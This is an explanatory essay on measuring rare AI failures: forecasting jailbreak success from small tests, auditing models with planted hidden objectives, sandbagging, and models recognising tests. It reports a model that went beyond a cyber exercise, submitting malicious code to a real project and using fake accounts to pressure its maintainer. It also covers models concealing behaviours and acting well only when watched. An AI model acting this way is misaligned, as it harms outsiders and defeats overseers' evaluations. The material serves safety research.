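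The risk in deployment comes mostly from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. The highest probability in a test of 1,000 queries should be near $Q(1{,}000)$, but the risk in a deployment with a million queries depends on $Q(1{,}000{,}000)$, which the test is too small to measure.

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls along a straight line, $a\psi + b$, with $a$ negative. At the score that one query in $n$ reaches, the share is $1/n$, so

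$$-\ln n = a\psi + b.$$

Solving for $\psi$ and converting back to a probability gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}, \qquad k = -\frac{1}{a}, \quad C = e^{b/a}.$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The negative base-10 logarithm of the probability falls from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value, and the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds again for each further tenfold drop in the share of queries.

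| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that one of them should reach | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the model gives one answer to each query, this curve implies about 1.3 failures per million queries. A test of 1,000 queries would have a more than 99.8% chance of finding no failures, yet a deployment of a million queries would have roughly a 70% chance of at least one. Using only the test result, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3,000 failures in that deployment.

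### How well the forecasts did

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the results on much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the highest ten. The errors in the table are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

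| Quantity forecast | Average error, highest ten scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The bell curve did badly because a curve that fits ordinary queries well can still be far off for the most dangerous ones. It also underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, and underestimates are more dangerous for a developer than overestimates.

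An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate, with 86% falling within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000.

Most of these results concern the probability of one specific sentence, although a model can give the same harmful instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether some query would succeed on more than half of its tries. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system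 prompts (standing instructions that prepare a model for a particular job). Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half, which corresponds to a clean result.

### Where the forecast breaks

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. A developer can draw the test queries from past usage, but past usage won't include attacks that people invent later.

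Even if the distribution stays the same, the ten highest scores may include none of the worst failures. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including it, so the fitted line will almost certainly be based only on the other queries. A million later queries would include the trick about ten times. Universal jailbreaks may well be like this, and software testing offers a precedent in the fuzzing runs where coverage suddenly jumped.

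Another limitation is that the experiments extrapolate over three powers of ten at most. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six powers of ten. The record of curves fitted to vulnerability reports is a reason for caution about extrapolating that far.

Within its range, the method can still help red-teamers decide what to do next. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

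### Estimating a rare output directly

Wu and Hilton had earlier studied a narrower problem, estimating the probability of one particular output when the inputs come from an exactly specified distribution. They used small language models and outputs of a single token (a word or part of a word) with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by taking over four billion samples, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling with that few runs almost always gives an estimate of zero.

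One approach is importance sampling, in which testers try suspicious inputs more often than they ordinarily occur and then correct for the oversampling. It is red-teaming in which testers also record how unusual each attack is. Suppose a suspicious type of input makes up one in a million ordinary inputs but half of a tester's 1,000 samples, and ten of those 500 fail. The failure rate within the type is 2%, so it contributes 2% of one in a million, or one in 50 million, to the overall failure rate.

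Importance sampling did best in the experiments, but it is of little use to a red team that finds nothing, because its estimate is zero without a failing input. Wu and Hilton's alternative needs no example of a failure. It fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution would lead to the unwanted output. They compare the situation to a cryptographic hash function, where nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate. The method's best version beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling. The models had at most four layers and the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, so the experiments were much simpler than a conversation with a commercial model.

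Later work is closer to real use. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) let a model begin many answers, use its internal activity to judge which beginnings seem most likely to end in the rare failure, and repeatedly shift effort to those. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety tasks, including with large modern models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics for similar purposes. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that needs only prompts and answers, for developers' customers and outside testers, who can't see a model's internals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents precise estimates for individual events as a complement to forecasts like those of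 Jones and colleagues. All of these methods require someone to specify the behaviour in advance.

### Audits in which somebody planted the behaviour

When nobody knows what behaviour to look for, we need to estimate the chance that an investigation would uncover it. Researchers can measure this as they do with software, by planting a flaw and checking whether investigators find it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was scored during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that didn't know the objective discovered it. That is 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The chance of discovery can also depend heavily on how much access teams have to the model. *AuditBench* reports that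 in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), teams that could only send prompts and read answers failed to identify the models that were underperforming on purpose.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the audit many times. It has 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

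| What the agent could use | Access to the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Prompts and answers | 35.5% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated auditor | Prompts and answers | 30.9% |
| Chat and automated text completion | Also raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | Also the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" | Also the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

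More access didn't guarantee a better audit. Honesty steering, which alters a model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditing agent followed these false leads. Automation mattered more than the type of access. When the agent had to operate text completion itself, it didn't use it at all in two-thirds of the runs.

The success rate also depended on the behaviour and on how the researchers planted it. With chat alone, the agent identified excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to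 confess.

These detection probabilities are for planted behaviours and may be too high for natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, while a behaviour that arises in ordinary training may be more diffuse. The agent also knew there was something to find, so it never had to decide whether a model had no hidden behaviour. In a real audit, somebody has to judge which of ten guesses, if any, is true.

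The error could also go the other way, because a natural behaviour may not have been trained to stay hidden, and a skilled team with weeks to work should do better than a small model with a short budget. The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% comes from training methods alone, and nobody knows which method produces models most like those with natural misbehaviour. A more direct check would be to give a model that has misbehaved in the real world to auditors who haven't heard about the incident, and count how many identify the behaviour.

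### When a model recognises a test

Like an ordinary program, a language model responds to the same input in the same way whether or not somebody is testing it, apart from random variation. But its input often contains clues that it is being tested. If the model behaves well when it detects those clues and badly otherwise, a clean result applies only to its behaviour under test, and repeating the same test won't reveal the difference.

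UK AISI faced this problem after an incident in July 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI then ran a follow-up study, introduced in its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), to find out whether the incident was a one-off.

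The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes 100 simulated exercises with a defined target and reports how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its written reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
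| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, while OpenAI's newer models attacked more often than GPT-5.5. The two clean results have different explanations. GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. The higher attack rate of its successors is consistent with this.

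The reasoning of Opus 5.5 is more reassuring, but Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test, so written reasoning can greatly understate a model's ability to recognise one. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't be confident that attacks fell because of better alignment rather than greater test awareness. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point.

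In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1, one of the newer models, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. This doesn't contradict the institute's 0.3%, because the two tests used different scenarios and definitions of harm, but nobody could have predicted the higher figure from the lower one.

A model's answers about its conduct don't reliably show how it will act. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 then usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 pieces. This is a reason to be careful with forecasts based on multiple-choice questions, like those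 of Jones and colleagues.

### What test awareness does to the probability

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model would attack outsiders in real use if that helped with its task. If the model mistook the developer's test for real work, the test would catch such a model 95% of the time, and a clean result would lower the 50% to about 5% by Bayes' rule.

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that a model of this kind would recognise the test and behave well throughout. The detection probability falls to $0.2 \times 0.95$, or 19%, and the probability after a clean result is

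$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.81}{0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5} \approx 45\%.$$

The test has barely changed the developer's view, although its report would look the same in both cases.

The 80% here is the chance that the model recognises the whole test, not the share of runs it recognises. If a model recognised a random 80% of 300 runs, applying the rule of three to the other 60 would give an upper bound on its attack rate of about 5% instead of 1%. But recognition is unlikely to be random. An easy opportunity to attack somebody may itself reveal that the run is a test, and the model would then behave well in exactly the runs meant to catch it.

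Awareness can also inflate the measured failure rate, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack on the belief that nobody will be hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Such reasoning also occurs during real work. In the July incident, Mythos 5 had described a real maintainer as simulated, and OpenAI found that its models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

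Test designers can remove some of the clues that a model is being tested by building tests from real traffic. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses prompts that resemble real use to estimate how common a behaviour is, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, the method loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. Red-teamers can make rare failures more common by constructing extreme situations, but this may make the test easier to recognise.
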